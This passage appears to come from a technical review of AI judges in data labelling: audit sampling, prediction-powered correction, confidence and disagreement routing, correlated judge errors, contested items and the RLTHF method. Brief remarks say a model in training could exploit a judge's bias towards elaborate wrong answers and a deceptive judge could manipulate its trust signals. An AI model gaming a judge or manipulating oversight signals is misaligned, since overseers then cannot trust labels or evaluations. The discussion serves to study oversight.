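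Very small chances of review can make the error estimate unstable. If a wrong verdict with a one-in-a-thousand chance of review happens to be checked, it adds 1,000 errors to the estimate. Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025) explain in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* that the best selection chance for an item is proportional to the typical size of the model's error on it. For right-or-wrong verdicts, this is the square root of the probability of an error, so a verdict with a 16% chance of being wrong should be twice as likely to be selected as one with a 4% chance.

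Developers do not know these probabilities, so they usually rely on the model's confidence. If the model is overconfident, the errors it makes with high confidence have very little chance of being selected, and the estimate varies widely from one sample to the next. Li and colleagues tested this on US election survey data and found that sampling by a poorly trained model's uncertainty gave less precise results than uniform sampling. They recommend blending the two methods, with more weight on uniform sampling when the uncertainty scores are unreliable. In their experiments, the blend was essentially never worse than either method alone.

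### Using the AI's verdicts and correcting their average

Audits can also make use of the verdicts that the AI judge has already given on every item. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced a way to combine plentiful predictions with a few trusted labels. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, write it for AI judges as

corrected average = AI average on the large set − average of (AI label − human label) on a random sample.

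The second term estimates how far the judge's average is off. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on long data-analysis tasks, provides an example. An AI judge marked the agents' answers right or wrong, and people marked 450 of the same answers without seeing its verdicts. The judge passed 22 answers that people failed and failed 9 that people passed. It therefore passed 13 more answers than people did, or 2.9% of the sample.

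Suppose the judge passes 60% of all the answers, and the 450 are a random sample of them. The corrected score is 60% − 2.9% = 57.1%. If the judge has marked a very large number of answers, the 95% margin of error is about 2.4 points either way. With the 450 human labels alone, the margin would be about 4.6 points, and people would have to label about 1,600 answers to match the corrected estimate's precision. The correction is more precise because the judge and the people usually agree, so the difference between their labels varies less than the labels themselves.

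The method stays unbiased even if the judge is poor, but it requires a random sample. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) points out that the predictions must also not depend on the audit labels. A team that uses audited items to rewrite the rubric or as worked examples for the judge therefore needs fresh items for the next estimate.

Uncorrected AI scores can be badly misleading. In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) compared translation systems using a language-model judge called GEMBA. They computed 95% confidence intervals, ranges that should contain the true difference between two systems 95% of the time. Intervals based on GEMBA alone contained the true difference about 30% of the time. The corrected intervals came close to 95% and were narrower than those based on human scores alone.

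Gligorić, Zrnic and colleagues combined the correction with confidence-guided sampling in *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (2024), which builds on *Active Statistical Inference* (2024). In its simplest form, the estimate starts with the AI's label for every item. For each item a person reviewed, it adds (human label − AI label)/π, where π is again the chance of selection. GPT-4o labelled the texts and stated its confidence. A second model, trained on the human labels collected so far, used that confidence to predict GPT-4o's errors, and the researchers used those predictions to set the selection chances.

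They tested the method on five quantities from studies of politeness, news headlines about global warming and political bias in the media. The method needed about 250 to 750 human labels to match the precision of 1,000. On the headlines, GPT-4o's labels alone gave an effect in the wrong direction, even though GPT-4o agreed with people more there than on the other tasks.

### A limit on how much human labelling a judge can save

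When AI labels are plentiful, the correction reduces the number of human labels needed for a given precision by a fraction of about ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the AI judge's labels and the human ones. A correlation of 0.5 reduces the number by a quarter, and a correlation of 0.7 reduces it by about half.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt proved in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (2024, presented at ICLR 2025) that ρ² cannot exceed one half if the judge's rate of agreement with the true marks is at least 50% but no higher than the score of the model it evaluates. Under these conditions, a developer who would need 2,000 human labels without the judge needs at least 1,000 with it, even if the judge labels an unlimited number of answers.

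A judge can agree with people on most answers and still save almost no human labels. Suppose a much stronger agent had taken *LongDS-Bench* and people had failed only 23 of its 450 answers, while the judge made the same 31 errors. The judge would still agree with people on 93% of the answers, but it would have passed 22 of the 23 wrong ones. The correlation between the judge's and people's verdicts would be about 0.03, which would save about 0.1% of the human labels.

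The proof covers right-or-wrong marks, unbiased estimates and human labels on a uniform random sample. A judge more accurate than the model it evaluates can save more labels. Dorner and colleagues show that a judge with half the model's error rate could reduce the number of human labels needed by up to three quarters. A judge can be this accurate when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. In the first version of the *LongDS-Bench* example, the agent was right 57% of the time and the judge 93%, so the limit did not apply.

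In experiments on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, adding an AI judge that gave right-or-wrong marks almost always made each human label worth less than two labels used without a judge. The exception was when leading models judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its final answers helped, but did not raise the value of a human label above two for the strongest models. Drawing the human-labelled sample separately from different groups of items changed little. For these models, adding a judge still rarely made each human label worth more than two from the same grouped sampling without a judge.

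The limit applies to measuring an average score. An AI judge could still save more labour in other tasks, such as flagging individual answers to inspect.

### When a corrected judge beats human labels alone

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, a paper for the ICML conference in 2026, use an older correction. People label a calibration set, which gives the judge's pass rate on right answers (q₁) and its fail rate on wrong ones (q₀). Then

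true score = (judge's score + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

The corrected estimate can be more precise than scoring the test directly with the same number of human labels, but only if the judge is accurate enough and the true score is far enough from 0% and 100%. A judge that is equally good at recognising right and wrong answers must be correct more than about 85% of the time. If it is correct 90% of the time, the correction helps when the true score is between about 17% and 83%. At 99%, the range widens to between about 1% and 99%.

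None of the seven judges Lee and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena met the condition, although GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier set of instructions. Prediction-powered inference has a less demanding requirement. Chen and colleagues proved that it is more precise than the older correction in large samples. A tuned version gives the AI labels less weight when they are unhelpful, so it should do no worse than human labels alone, but with few human labels it can do worse. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *No Free Lunch* that, for normally distributed data, the correlation between AI and human labels must be at least 1/√(n − 2) for the AI labels to help, which is 0.2 with 27 human labels.

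One advantage of the older correction is that it remains valid when the new test contains a different share of right answers from the calibration set, as long as the judge's two accuracy rates stay the same. Fiedler's *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that these rates can change sharply with the model being judged. Fiedler measured judges by q₀ + q₁ − 1, which is 0 for a judge no better than guessing and 1 for a perfect one. On biology questions, Mistral Large scored 0.38 when judging Qwen 2.5 7B and only 0.09 when judging Gemma 3 12B. Reusing one model's calibration for the other could give a confident result that ranks the two in the wrong order. Developers therefore need to repeat both audits and calibration as training changes the model.

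### Cost and rare disasters

Random audits add a modest cost for ordinary preference labels. In a pipeline that already sends 100,000 of a million items to people, 3,000 extra checks add 3% to the human work and cost $3,000 to $30,000 at $1 to $10 per label. Expert reviewers cost more, but developers can plan the size of an audit with the formulas in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026). Developers may also object that random audits miss the rare disasters that matter most.

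Better methods can also get more from a small number of human labels. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, accept a little bias to reduce random variation. With items grouped by the judge's confidence, their method cut the mean squared error by up to about 30% compared with the strongest alternative. The gains were largest when human labels were scarce. Unell, Dullerud and colleagues, in *Smarter Sampling for LLM Judges*, measured agreement between the judge and people up to 41% more precisely than random sampling did.

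Random checks are poorly suited to catching very rare errors, even disastrous ones. For a 95% chance of catching an error that occurs once in a million items, people would have to check about 3 million items. AI labels offer little help at such low rates. If one answer in 100,000 is dangerous and an AI judge wrongly flags 1% of safe answers, it raises about 1,000 false alarms for every dangerous answer. Human reviewers also make mistakes. If one verdict in a thousand is wrong and reviewers wrongly reject 1% of correct verdicts, an audit of 3,000 verdicts produces about 30 false alarms and includes about 3 real errors. A second reviewer who checks only the rejected verdicts can dismiss many of the false alarms but will not see the errors that the first reviewer missed.

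Developers can audit known dangerous subjects separately, just as they can calibrate for them separately. If medical questions make up 5% of accepted items, as in the earlier example, a uniform audit of 300 items includes only about 15 medical questions. Drawing all 300 items from the medical questions gives a 95% chance of catching an error that affects 1% of them. Developers can rely only on the general audit to find dangers nobody has thought to list. It can put an upper limit on how common the resulting errors are, but it cannot rule them out.

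Even a successful audit leaves most errors in place. In the earlier example of 27,000 wrong verdicts among 900,000 accepted ones, 3,000 random checks will find about 90 of the errors. The overseer can then estimate that roughly 3% of the accepted verdicts are wrong, and can raise the threshold, rewrite the rubric or halt training. The remaining 26,900 or so wrong verdicts stay in the training data until someone acts on that estimate.

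## Tests of whether confidence and disagreement pick out the right cases

An audit can estimate how many accepted verdicts are wrong, but it finds few of them. Correcting individual errors depends on the routing rule, which is usually based on the AI judge's confidence or on disagreement. To be useful, a rule that defers 30% of items to people should catch much more than 30% of the judge's errors, and people should judge those items more accurately than the AI does.

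### How well confidence finds errors

*JEV-as-a-Judge* tests confidence-based routing on several thousand judgements. The first judge is Jev, a commercial model from TypeSafe that returns a probability for each allowed verdict but no explanation. The researchers used Jev's highest probability as its confidence and sent doubtful items to GPT-6, which costs 277 times as much. The experiment therefore does not test human review.

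On 4,850 items from three public test sets, Jev was right on 55% of the items with confidence below 0.6 and 98% of those with a confidence of 1. In a stricter test, the researchers set a confidence threshold of 0.9 using 96 pairs of answers, then applied it to 1,610 other pairs. The rule sent 31.5% of these to GPT-6, including 85% of the pairs Jev got wrong. Together, the two judges were right on 93.4% of pairs, compared with 92.5% for GPT-6 alone. About 22 of Jev's errors were among the roughly 1,100 pairs that were not sent on, so replacing GPT-6 with perfect human reviewers would have raised accuracy to about 98.6%.

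The share of pairs deferred depended heavily on the task. At the same threshold, Jev deferred 25% of pairs from RewardBench, which mixes chat, safety and reasoning, and 65% from JudgeBench, which tests knowledge, reasoning, maths and code. A threshold chosen on one mix of tasks can also fail on another. With GPT-5.6 as the second judge, the same procedure gave a threshold of 0.7, and accuracy on JudgeBench fell 4.8 points below that of GPT-5.6 alone. Only 32 of the 96 pairs used to choose the threshold came from JudgeBench. For a live test on two new sets of tasks, the researchers picked each threshold with a more cautious rule, using 100 pairs with known correct verdicts from each set. The pipeline then matched GPT-6's accuracy of 90.2%, but it deferred 74% of pairs.

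Jev's confidence was a poorer guide when the worse answer was more elaborately written. In those cases, 7.9% of its verdicts with a confidence of at least 0.9 were wrong, compared with 1.5% when the better answer was more elaborate. A model in training could learn to exploit this weakness. On free-form answers with no reference text to check against, Jev agreed with human labels only 53.5% of the time, at an average confidence of 0.91. Its confidence there did not separate right verdicts from wrong ones at all, so no confidence threshold would help. GPT-5.4 agreed with the human labels 56.0% of the time and was even more confident.

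### A predictor trained on past mistakes

A developer can train a small model to predict when the AI judge will be wrong, instead of relying on one confidence figure. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at the company Zefr, tried this for content moderation in *LLM Performance Predictors*. They had a language model decide whether a text or video broke a rule, and recorded the probabilities behind its answer, the confidence it stated, and whether it answered "inconclusive" because of missing evidence or an unclear rule. They trained a simple regression on these signals, using cases with known answers, to estimate the chance that the model's decision was right.

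On 1,680 English texts, each of which could be labeled for several kinds of harm, the predictor separated right decisions from wrong ones better than raw confidence did for all seven language models tested. The chance that a right decision scored higher than a wrong one rose from 0.84 to 0.93 for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 0.905 to 0.906 for GPT-4o. On 1,500 short videos in 12 languages, the predictor did better than raw confidence for only three of nine models. The video training set had about 800 examples, compared with about 3,500 for the texts, and the videos were harder to judge.

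Bachar and colleagues also report large savings. For GPT-4o-mini on the texts, the best rule based on raw confidence required 331 reviews at a reported cost of $132, while the predictor required 148 at a reported cost of $38. The fall in reviews is real, but the dollar figures overstate the benefit because the cost formula counts the saving from each caught error twice. It excludes caught errors from the missed ones, then subtracts their cost from the total again.

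The paper's numbers allow a rough correction. Trusting the model on everything costs $127 for 150 errors, or about 85 cents per error. A review costs about 64% of that, or 54 cents, so 148 reviews cost about $80. Adding the errors that the predictor missed brings the total to roughly $120, while the confidence rule costs more than $200. The predictor therefore selected cases much better than raw confidence did, but using it was only slightly cheaper than trusting the model on everything. At these prices, Chow's rule would defer an item only if the model had less than a 36% chance of being right.

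The calculation also assumes that reviewers catch every error among the deferred items. If they miss some, even the small remaining saving could disappear.

### Ignorance and real disagreement

An AI judge may have low confidence on an item because it does not know what people would say, or because it correctly expects them to disagree. More human labels help with the first kind of uncertainty, called epistemic, but do not remove the second, called aleatoric. Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, argues that developers should use expert labels to reduce epistemic uncertainty and proposes a way to measure it. Lail works at Composo AI, an AI evaluation company.

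For each item, the AI judge predicts what share of the people it stands in for would choose each label. A regression then estimates how many human labels that prediction is worth, which Lail calls trust. The regression learns this from labels the developer already has, using features such as how closely the item resembles ones that people have labelled. Finally, the method adds any human labels on the item to the judge's prediction.

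Suppose the judge predicts that half the pool would call a reply harmful, and its prediction counts as five labels. Ten people then label the reply, and eight call it harmful. The prediction adds 2.5 "harmful" labels to their eight, so the new estimate is (2.5 + 8) / 15, or 70%.

Lail measures total uncertainty by entropy, which is 0 bits if the next label is certain and 1 bit if two labels are equally likely. It splits exactly into

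total uncertainty = expected disagreement in the pool + what one more label would reveal about the pool.

The last term is the epistemic part. Consider two replies that both have an estimated 50–50 split. The estimate for the first rests only on the judge's prediction, which is given the weight of five labels. The second also has 100 human labels, split evenly. Total uncertainty is 1 bit for both, but the epistemic part is about 0.13 bits for the first and less than 0.01 bits for the second. A routing rule based on total uncertainty treats the two replies alike, although a new label would give the judge far more information about the first.

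#### The dice test

Lail first tested the method on 500 imaginary three-sided dice, because their true probabilities were known exactly. The judge, GPT-5.6 Terra, predicted how 100 rolls of each die would fall. It received no description for a quarter of the dice and a weak, directional or strong description for the rest. The weak descriptions revealed little more than that the die was weighted. The error was the sum of the gaps between predicted and true probabilities, which can range from 0 to 2.

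The judge's stated confidence was almost useless. With no description, it averaged 90.9 out of 100, even though the average error was 0.53. With a weak description, the error was almost the same, at 0.54, but confidence fell to 0.4. With a strong description, the predictions were nearly perfect, with an error of 0.007, but confidence averaged only 14.8. Across all the dice, confidence rose slightly with error, and picking the least confident predictions for review did no better than picking at random.

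Lail's estimates were more informative. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match in ranking and 0 is no relation, the estimate of epistemic uncertainty (from the judge's lack of knowledge) had a correlation of 0.66 with the judge's true error and 0.08 with the true disagreement, which for a die means the unpredictability of its rolls. The estimate of aleatoric uncertainty (from disagreement) had a correlation of 0.45 with disagreement and −0.12 with error. As the method received real rolls, the epistemic estimate fell from 0.190 to 0.052, while the aleatoric estimate barely changed. However, the regression's inputs included which of the four kinds of description each die had, and developers rarely have such a clear clue to a judge's epistemic uncertainty.

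#### The test on human disagreement

The second test used ChaosNLI, a collection of 3,113 sentence pairs. For each pair, 100 people had marked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither. Lail gave the method between 0 and 10 of those labels per item and set aside half of all the labels to measure the true split. Each routing rule then picked 10% of the items for further labels, and the table shows how much each choice reduced the total error in the estimated splits.

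| How the rule picked items | Error removed |
|---|---|
| Highest epistemic uncertainty | 15.0 |
| Fewest existing labels | 14.3 |
| At random | 8.3 |
| Highest total uncertainty | 8.2 |
| Lowest stated confidence | 8.1 |

Routing by ignorance removed 83% more error than routing by total uncertainty, which was no better than chance. Simply picking the items with the fewest labels did almost as well as Lail's method, and the difference was well within random variation. Lail's planned main comparison used a related measure, the expected benefit of one more label. Routing by this measure removed 12.7 units of error, but its advantage over total uncertainty was inconclusive.

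The near tie arose because the regression gave almost every prediction the same trust, about five labels. The sentence pairs were too similar for the judge to be much more familiar with some than with others, so only the number of existing labels distinguished the items. In a typical hybrid pipeline, new items have no human labels, so that difference disappears too. Lail's method can then beat total uncertainty only if it can tell familiar items from unfamiliar ones, which it has so far done only with dice. Lail also notes that the method has no defence against a deceptive judge that manipulates the clues used to set its trust score.

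Both experiments used one model and one style of prompt, so a better prompt might have produced more accurate confidence estimates. In *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge*, Hsiao (2026), who works at Cisco, found that wording matters a great deal. Hsiao told AI judges that they had been overconfident in the past and had them argue for both possible verdicts before deciding. On tests of whether texts were faithful to their sources, this cut Claude Sonnet 4.5's calibration error from 8.9% to 3.8%. Older models became less accurate under the same instructions, while newer ones mostly did not.

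For recent GPT models, confidence stated in words also held up better than token probabilities when the task became more subjective. This helps developers because Claude has never provided token probabilities and Gemini no longer does. Hsiao tested scores for single answers and did not use them to route items to people. The findings show that a bad result for stated confidence may be due to the prompt, but developers still have to check each combination of model, prompt and task against human labels.

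### Why AI judges that err together raise no alarm

Instead of using a confidence score, a system can ask several AI judges and send the items they disagree on to a person. This works if the judges make different mistakes. If two judges are each right 92% of the time and their errors are independent, the second will disagree with 92% of the first one's errors. But a comparison of two answers has only one wrong verdict, so two judges that are both wrong always agree. Their agreement makes the wrong verdict look more reliable, and the system accepts it.

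Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same mistakes, using more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing among the wrong options. Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, adjusted for the agreement that accuracy alone would produce and also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models improve.

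A judge that shares a mistake with the model in training will also mark that mistake as correct. Goel and colleagues found that judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for the models' accuracy. In one case, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the small Qwen model scored 41% on a multiple-choice version of the questions and the Llama model scored 51%. A judge from another company may still share the mistakes of the model in training.

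#### Counting independent votes

A standard formula converts a panel of judges into an equivalent number of independent ones. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, then

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ).

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured a correlation of 0.391 among nine judges from seven model families, which makes them equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. At that correlation, adding more judges could not raise the total above about 2.6 (1/0.391).

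Kohli tested the panel of nine judges on 1,000 items from ChaosNLI and treated the majority view of the 100 human annotators as correct. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. On 22 of the 51, the judges gave different wrong labels, so a rule that sends disagreements to people would still have caught them. On the other 29, all nine gave the same wrong label, so the rule would have missed them.

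The panel was unanimous on 319 of the 1,000 items, so a pipeline that accepted only unanimous verdicts would have sent the other 681 to people. About 9% of the accepted labels would still have been wrong. The sample was unusually hard because Kohli drew a third of it from the items on which people disagreed most, but shared difficulty explained only a small part of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved.

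Newer and better judges still share many of their errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs of answers. Each was right on 91% to 93% of pairs, but they made the same errors 7.7 times as often as independent judges would, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. At 92% accuracy, this means that a second judge repeats about 60% of the first judge's errors. A disagreement rule would therefore flag only about 40% of those errors, compared with 92% if the judges were independent.

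Hossain and colleagues found that adding five small open models to a judging panel of six leading ones raised the effective number of independent votes from 1.9 to 3.8. But the small models were right only 66% of the time, so a rule that sent an item to people whenever one of them dissented would refer many verdicts that were already correct.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows the same tension with a larger panel of 15 models. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so flagging any dissent would catch nearly every error. But the majority vote picked the right answer on only 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. When models failed on a question, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

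#### Can a second judge catch confident errors?

Shared errors are most serious when the judge is also confident, because then neither disagreement nor confidence flags them. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared Jev with three fast, low-priced language models on 5,003 judgements about essays, conversations, chemistry answers and other texts. On the errors Jev made with most confidence, 96.0% of the language models' verdicts repeated its mistake, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. More expensive versions of the same models repeated the errors too. Even with thresholds chosen using the correct answers, sending Jev's uncertain items to another model beat the best single judge by at most 2.7 points.

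*JEV-as-a-Judge* reports a more favourable result. GPT-6 corrected 60 of the 75 errors that Jev made on JudgeBench. The difference is probably due to the tasks. A stronger model can solve a maths problem that Jev got wrong, but rating an essay or a conversation depends more on the standard that the human raters applied, and several models can misread that standard in the same way. Rao and Callison-Burch found that Jev and the language models gave lower ratings than people did on most of the graded criteria, which could happen if the raters followed conventions that weren't in the rubric.

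When AI judges all appear to make the same error, the human label is sometimes at fault. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026), three AI judges all passed 45 of 1,000 proofs that the human grader failed. A stronger model then regraded 25 of them without seeing the earlier grades, agreeing with the human on 15 and with the judges on 10. In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, a member of the research team rechecked 26 answers from HaluEval, a test of factual answers, that both Jev and GPT-6 had apparently got wrong. The evidence did not support the original label on 24 of them. Agreement among AI judges is therefore weak evidence that a verdict is right, but a conflict with one human label does not prove that the judges are wrong.

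### Contested items and whose view decides them

People disagree about many outputs, and rechecking the facts does not always resolve the disagreement. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) asked 21 AI judges which of two responses was better overall and how the two compared on 87 qualities, such as clarity, correctness and detail. When two judges chose different winners, they still agreed on 86% of the qualities. In one case, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over two home workout plans. All of them found one plan more specific and nearly all found the other more insightful, but they differed over which of these qualities mattered more.

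A small test with people gave a similar result. On 21 cases chosen because AI judges disagreed, pairs of human raters agreed on the better response only 57.6% of the time, but they agreed on individual qualities 92.8% of the time. The test had only seven raters, and the researchers picked the cases, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere. Not all disputes are about priorities, however. When AI judges chose different winners, they agreed on which response was more factually accurate only 64% of the time. It makes sense to send disputes about accuracy to a reviewer who can check the facts.

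Reviewers who weigh competing qualities, however, can disagree even when they are all careful and honest. Suppose a user asks for jokes and a chatbot writes two sets, one of which includes a joke about a religion. Suppose also that 60% of the population the developer wants to serve prefer the set with that joke and 40% prefer the other. A reviewer chosen at random from this population will give the majority's answer 60% of the time, and two reviewers will disagree 48% of the time. Using more skilled reviewers does not change this, because each verdict is still a sample of one from a divided population.

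#### Four ways to settle a contested item

A majority vote is the simplest solution, and with enough voters it reliably selects the set with the joke. It treats everyone's vote equally and makes the result depend less on chance, but a vote among three random people still picks the majority's favourite only 65% of the time. The final label also doesn't show how close the vote was, and a group that is always in the minority never gets its choice.

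The developer can instead choose who sits on the panel. Suppose members of the religion make up 20% of the population, and 80% of them object to the joke, compared with 30% of everyone else. Overall, 40% object. On a panel with half its seats reserved for members of the religion, 55% would object on average, and the verdict would probably change. A technique called jury learning makes this choice explicit. It trains a model to predict how individual annotators would label an item, and the developer specifies the makeup of the panel whose vote the model predicts. The developer then doesn't have to assemble a real panel for every item. But the method relies on predictions of what members of each group think, and somebody has to justify the number of seats each group gets.

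The developer can keep the whole distribution of views, and avoid declaring a winner too early, by recording the vote as 0.6, just as Bai and colleagues recorded the probabilities from their AI judge. Under the formula for reward models, a 60% preference corresponds to a score gap of only about 0.4, so the reward model learns that the question is close. A label of 1 would push the scores as far apart as training allows. However, training still rewards the chatbot for giving the answer with the higher score, so it will favour the majority's choice unless the developer also uses the split in another way, for example by having the chatbot ask what kind of humour the user likes.

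Finally, the developer can write a policy, such as a rule that the chatbot should tell jokes about religion only if the user asks for them. One decision then covers thousands of similar items, and outsiders can read and criticise it. But writing a precise enough policy is hard. If a rubric requires answers to be funny and respectful, for example, the AI judge still has to decide what to do when the two conflict.

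Cao and colleagues set priorities more directly by keeping each judge's verdicts on the individual qualities and learning from labelled examples how much each quality should count. This raised average agreement with the reference labels from 66.5% to 72.0%. Learned weights did better than a written rubric for three of the four judges, and about equally well for the fourth, when both used the same six qualities. On the three datasets where they varied the number of examples, most of the benefit came from the first 128 to 256 labels. But the weights reproduce the priorities of whoever supplied the labels, and longer answers tended to win in one of the datasets and lose in another.

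#### Should contested items go to people at all?

The main argument for sending contested items to people is legitimacy, because people can give reasons for their decisions and be held responsible for them. The verdict on a contested item depends on whose priorities are applied, and an AI judge applies those it acquired in training. Cao and colleagues found that Gemma-4-31B gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness, while the older Gemma-3-27B gave more weight to empathy than to correctness. A developer who replaces one model with the other changes which priorities are applied, possibly without noticing.

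Lail's analysis instead supports spending money on human votes where the judge lacks a fact. If the judge already expects people to split 60–40, another vote barely helps it predict the next one. On this view, routing by total uncertainty is especially wasteful because it keeps sending people questions on which they will never agree.

This objection holds only once the judge has a good estimate of how people would split. On ChaosNLI, the judge's estimates were about three times as far off as sampling error alone would explain, so some labels on contested items could still improve them. The analysis also assumes that the pool of annotators is the right authority, which is often disputed. Legitimacy is a reason to involve people in contested questions, but not necessarily as reviewers who answer one item at a time. Once a few labels have shown that opinion is divided, a developer gets more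 from a decision by the people responsible for the policy, who can settle all similar items at once.

Bachar and colleagues built a version of this into their moderation system. When the language model labels a case "inconclusive" because the rule is unclear, the case prompts an update to the guidelines or further training. Cases with missing evidence go to senior reviewers. The system depends on the model to flag both kinds of case, and the model labeled fewer than 5% of cases in the video data "inconclusive" for either reason. If the model confidently applies its own reading of an unclear rule, the people who write the rules never learn that the rule can be read in more than one way.

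## Experiments that build training data with a small share of human labels

Developers collect labels to train models, so the accuracy of individual labels is only an intermediate result. Two projects built training sets from AI labels and a small share of human labels, and both report large gains from the human share. However, the first collected no new human labels for its experiments, and people checked less than 2% of the data in the second.

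### How RLTHF looks for mislabelled pairs

*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025), short for reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback, describes a method that uses a reward model to look for mistakes in an AI judge's labels. The team, from Microsoft and the University of California, Los Angeles, presented the work at the ICML conference.

First, GPT-4o reads every pair of answers and marks the better one. The developer then trains a reward model on those labels and uses it to score both answers in each pair:

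reward difference = score of the answer GPT-4o chose − score of the answer it rejected.

A reward model can contradict some of its own training labels because it learns patterns that hold across many pairs. If GPT-4o usually picks the more accurate summary but picks the less accurate one in a particular pair, the reward model will tend to follow the general pattern and score the rejected summary higher. The chosen summary's score minus the rejected summary's score is then negative, which suggests that the label is wrong.

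The method sorts the pairs from the largest difference to the smallest and looks for two sharp bends in the curve. Labels before the first bend, the "elbow", are mostly right, and those after the second, the "knee", are the most likely to be wrong. The method also marks the elbow's mirror image, so an elbow at a difference of +3 has a mirror point at −3. Beyond the mirror point, the scores contradict GPT-4o's choice as strongly as they support it before the elbow, and the method reverses those labels without human review. People start labelling at the mirror point, where mistakes are still common but the scores are less one-sided.

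The next reward model is trained on the human labels, each repeated four times, and on the AI labels that the current scores support most clearly. This training set excludes pairs near the knee, and the excluded range is wide in early rounds and narrower later. The new model produces a new curve, and people label the next batch of suspicious pairs.

Xu and colleagues ran this cycle on a random quarter of each dataset, and people labelled 4% of that quarter in each round. The last reward model then labelled the full dataset, so every label used to train the language model came from that reward model, even for pairs that people had already labelled.

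### What the targeted labels achieved

On HH-RLHF, a collection of conversations that Anthropic had people compare for helpfulness and harmlessness, accuracy on test pairs rose from 74.7% for GPT-4o to 89.6% with human labels on 6% of the data, or about 9,700 labels. On TL;DR, the Reddit summaries that Jung and colleagues also used, it rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with human labels on 7%, or about 6,500. Because the cycle ran on a quarter of the data, people would have to label about a quarter of the pairs it searched.

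As a baseline, the team mixed the same number of randomly chosen human labels into GPT-4o's labels. With 6% human labels, each targeted label raised accuracy 15.9 times as much as a random one on HH-RLHF and 5.3 times as much on TL;DR. Random labels therefore raised accuracy by only about one point on HH-RLHF.

The paper's ablations, which remove one part of the method at a time, suggest that this advantage comes from something other than the choice of pairs. They used the cheaper GPT-4o mini as the first judge and ran for five rounds.

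| Version of the method | HH-RLHF accuracy | TL;DR accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first round | 75.0% | 74.7% |
| No human labels | 75.7% | 75.2% |
| Targeted human labels, without repetition or a margin at the knee | 75.8% | 76.0% |
| Full method | 87.7% | 83.7% |

Targeted human labels had almost no benefit until the method repeated them and removed the doubtful AI labels around them. The random baseline used neither step, and the paper itself calls it a "strawman". A fairer test would apply both steps to randomly chosen labels. Without that test, we can't tell how much of the 15.9-fold advantage comes from picking the right pairs.

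Adding the human labels in rounds also helped. By the fourth round, accuracy was up to 4.2 points higher than when the same number of labels was added all at once. The method made up for a weaker judge too. GPT-4o mini started 2.6 points behind GPT-4o on HH-RLHF and 5.6 points behind on TL;DR, but with 10% human labels the gap nearly closed on both.

### Where the "human" labels came from

According to the appendix, the human labels were already in the public datasets. When the method selected an item for human labeling, the researchers used its stored label.

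Before the experiments, Xu and colleagues trained a reward model on all the original human labels and reversed every label it contradicted, which was 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR. They then used the resulting labels both as the stored human answers and as the ground truth for measuring accuracy.

The team made this change because annotators with heavy workloads make mistakes, and those mistakes end up in the same part of the curve as the pairs that are hard for the AI. The researchers also tested the change by training a language model on each version of the labels. The altered labels gave better results on both datasets, although another AI judged the comparison.

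Even so, the change makes the test easier. The ground truth now follows patterns that a reward model could learn from the data, and RLTHF uses a reward model to find errors. Real reviewers sometimes give verdicts that break those patterns, either by mistake or because they hold a minority view or have checked a fact. The reversal removed both kinds of verdict from the experiment. RLTHF recovered a known set of labels from a small part of it, but it is still unknown whether 6% of the labeling effort would work as well with real reviewers.

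For the final comparison, the team trained a language model with 3 billion parameters on each of the same sets of labels. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from the pairs without a separate reward model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then compared each trained model's answers with those of the model before preference training.

| Labels used for training | Win rate on HH-RLHF | Win rate on TL;DR |
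|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o plus random human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All human (as altered) | 55.7% | 60.2% |

With 4,000 test prompts, each of these figures has a margin of error of about 1.5 points, so the lead over full human labelling is small. Xu and colleagues attribute the lead to cleaner training data. No people compared the answers, so it could also arise because a reward model's labels match another language model's judgments more closely than human labels do.

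### A glance at the confident region

RLTHF includes one human check on the labels before the elbow. Before the first round of corrections, people look at a sample of these pairs, less than 0.1% of the data. If they often disagree with GPT-4o, the developer rewrites the model's instructions, though this was never necessary in the experiments.

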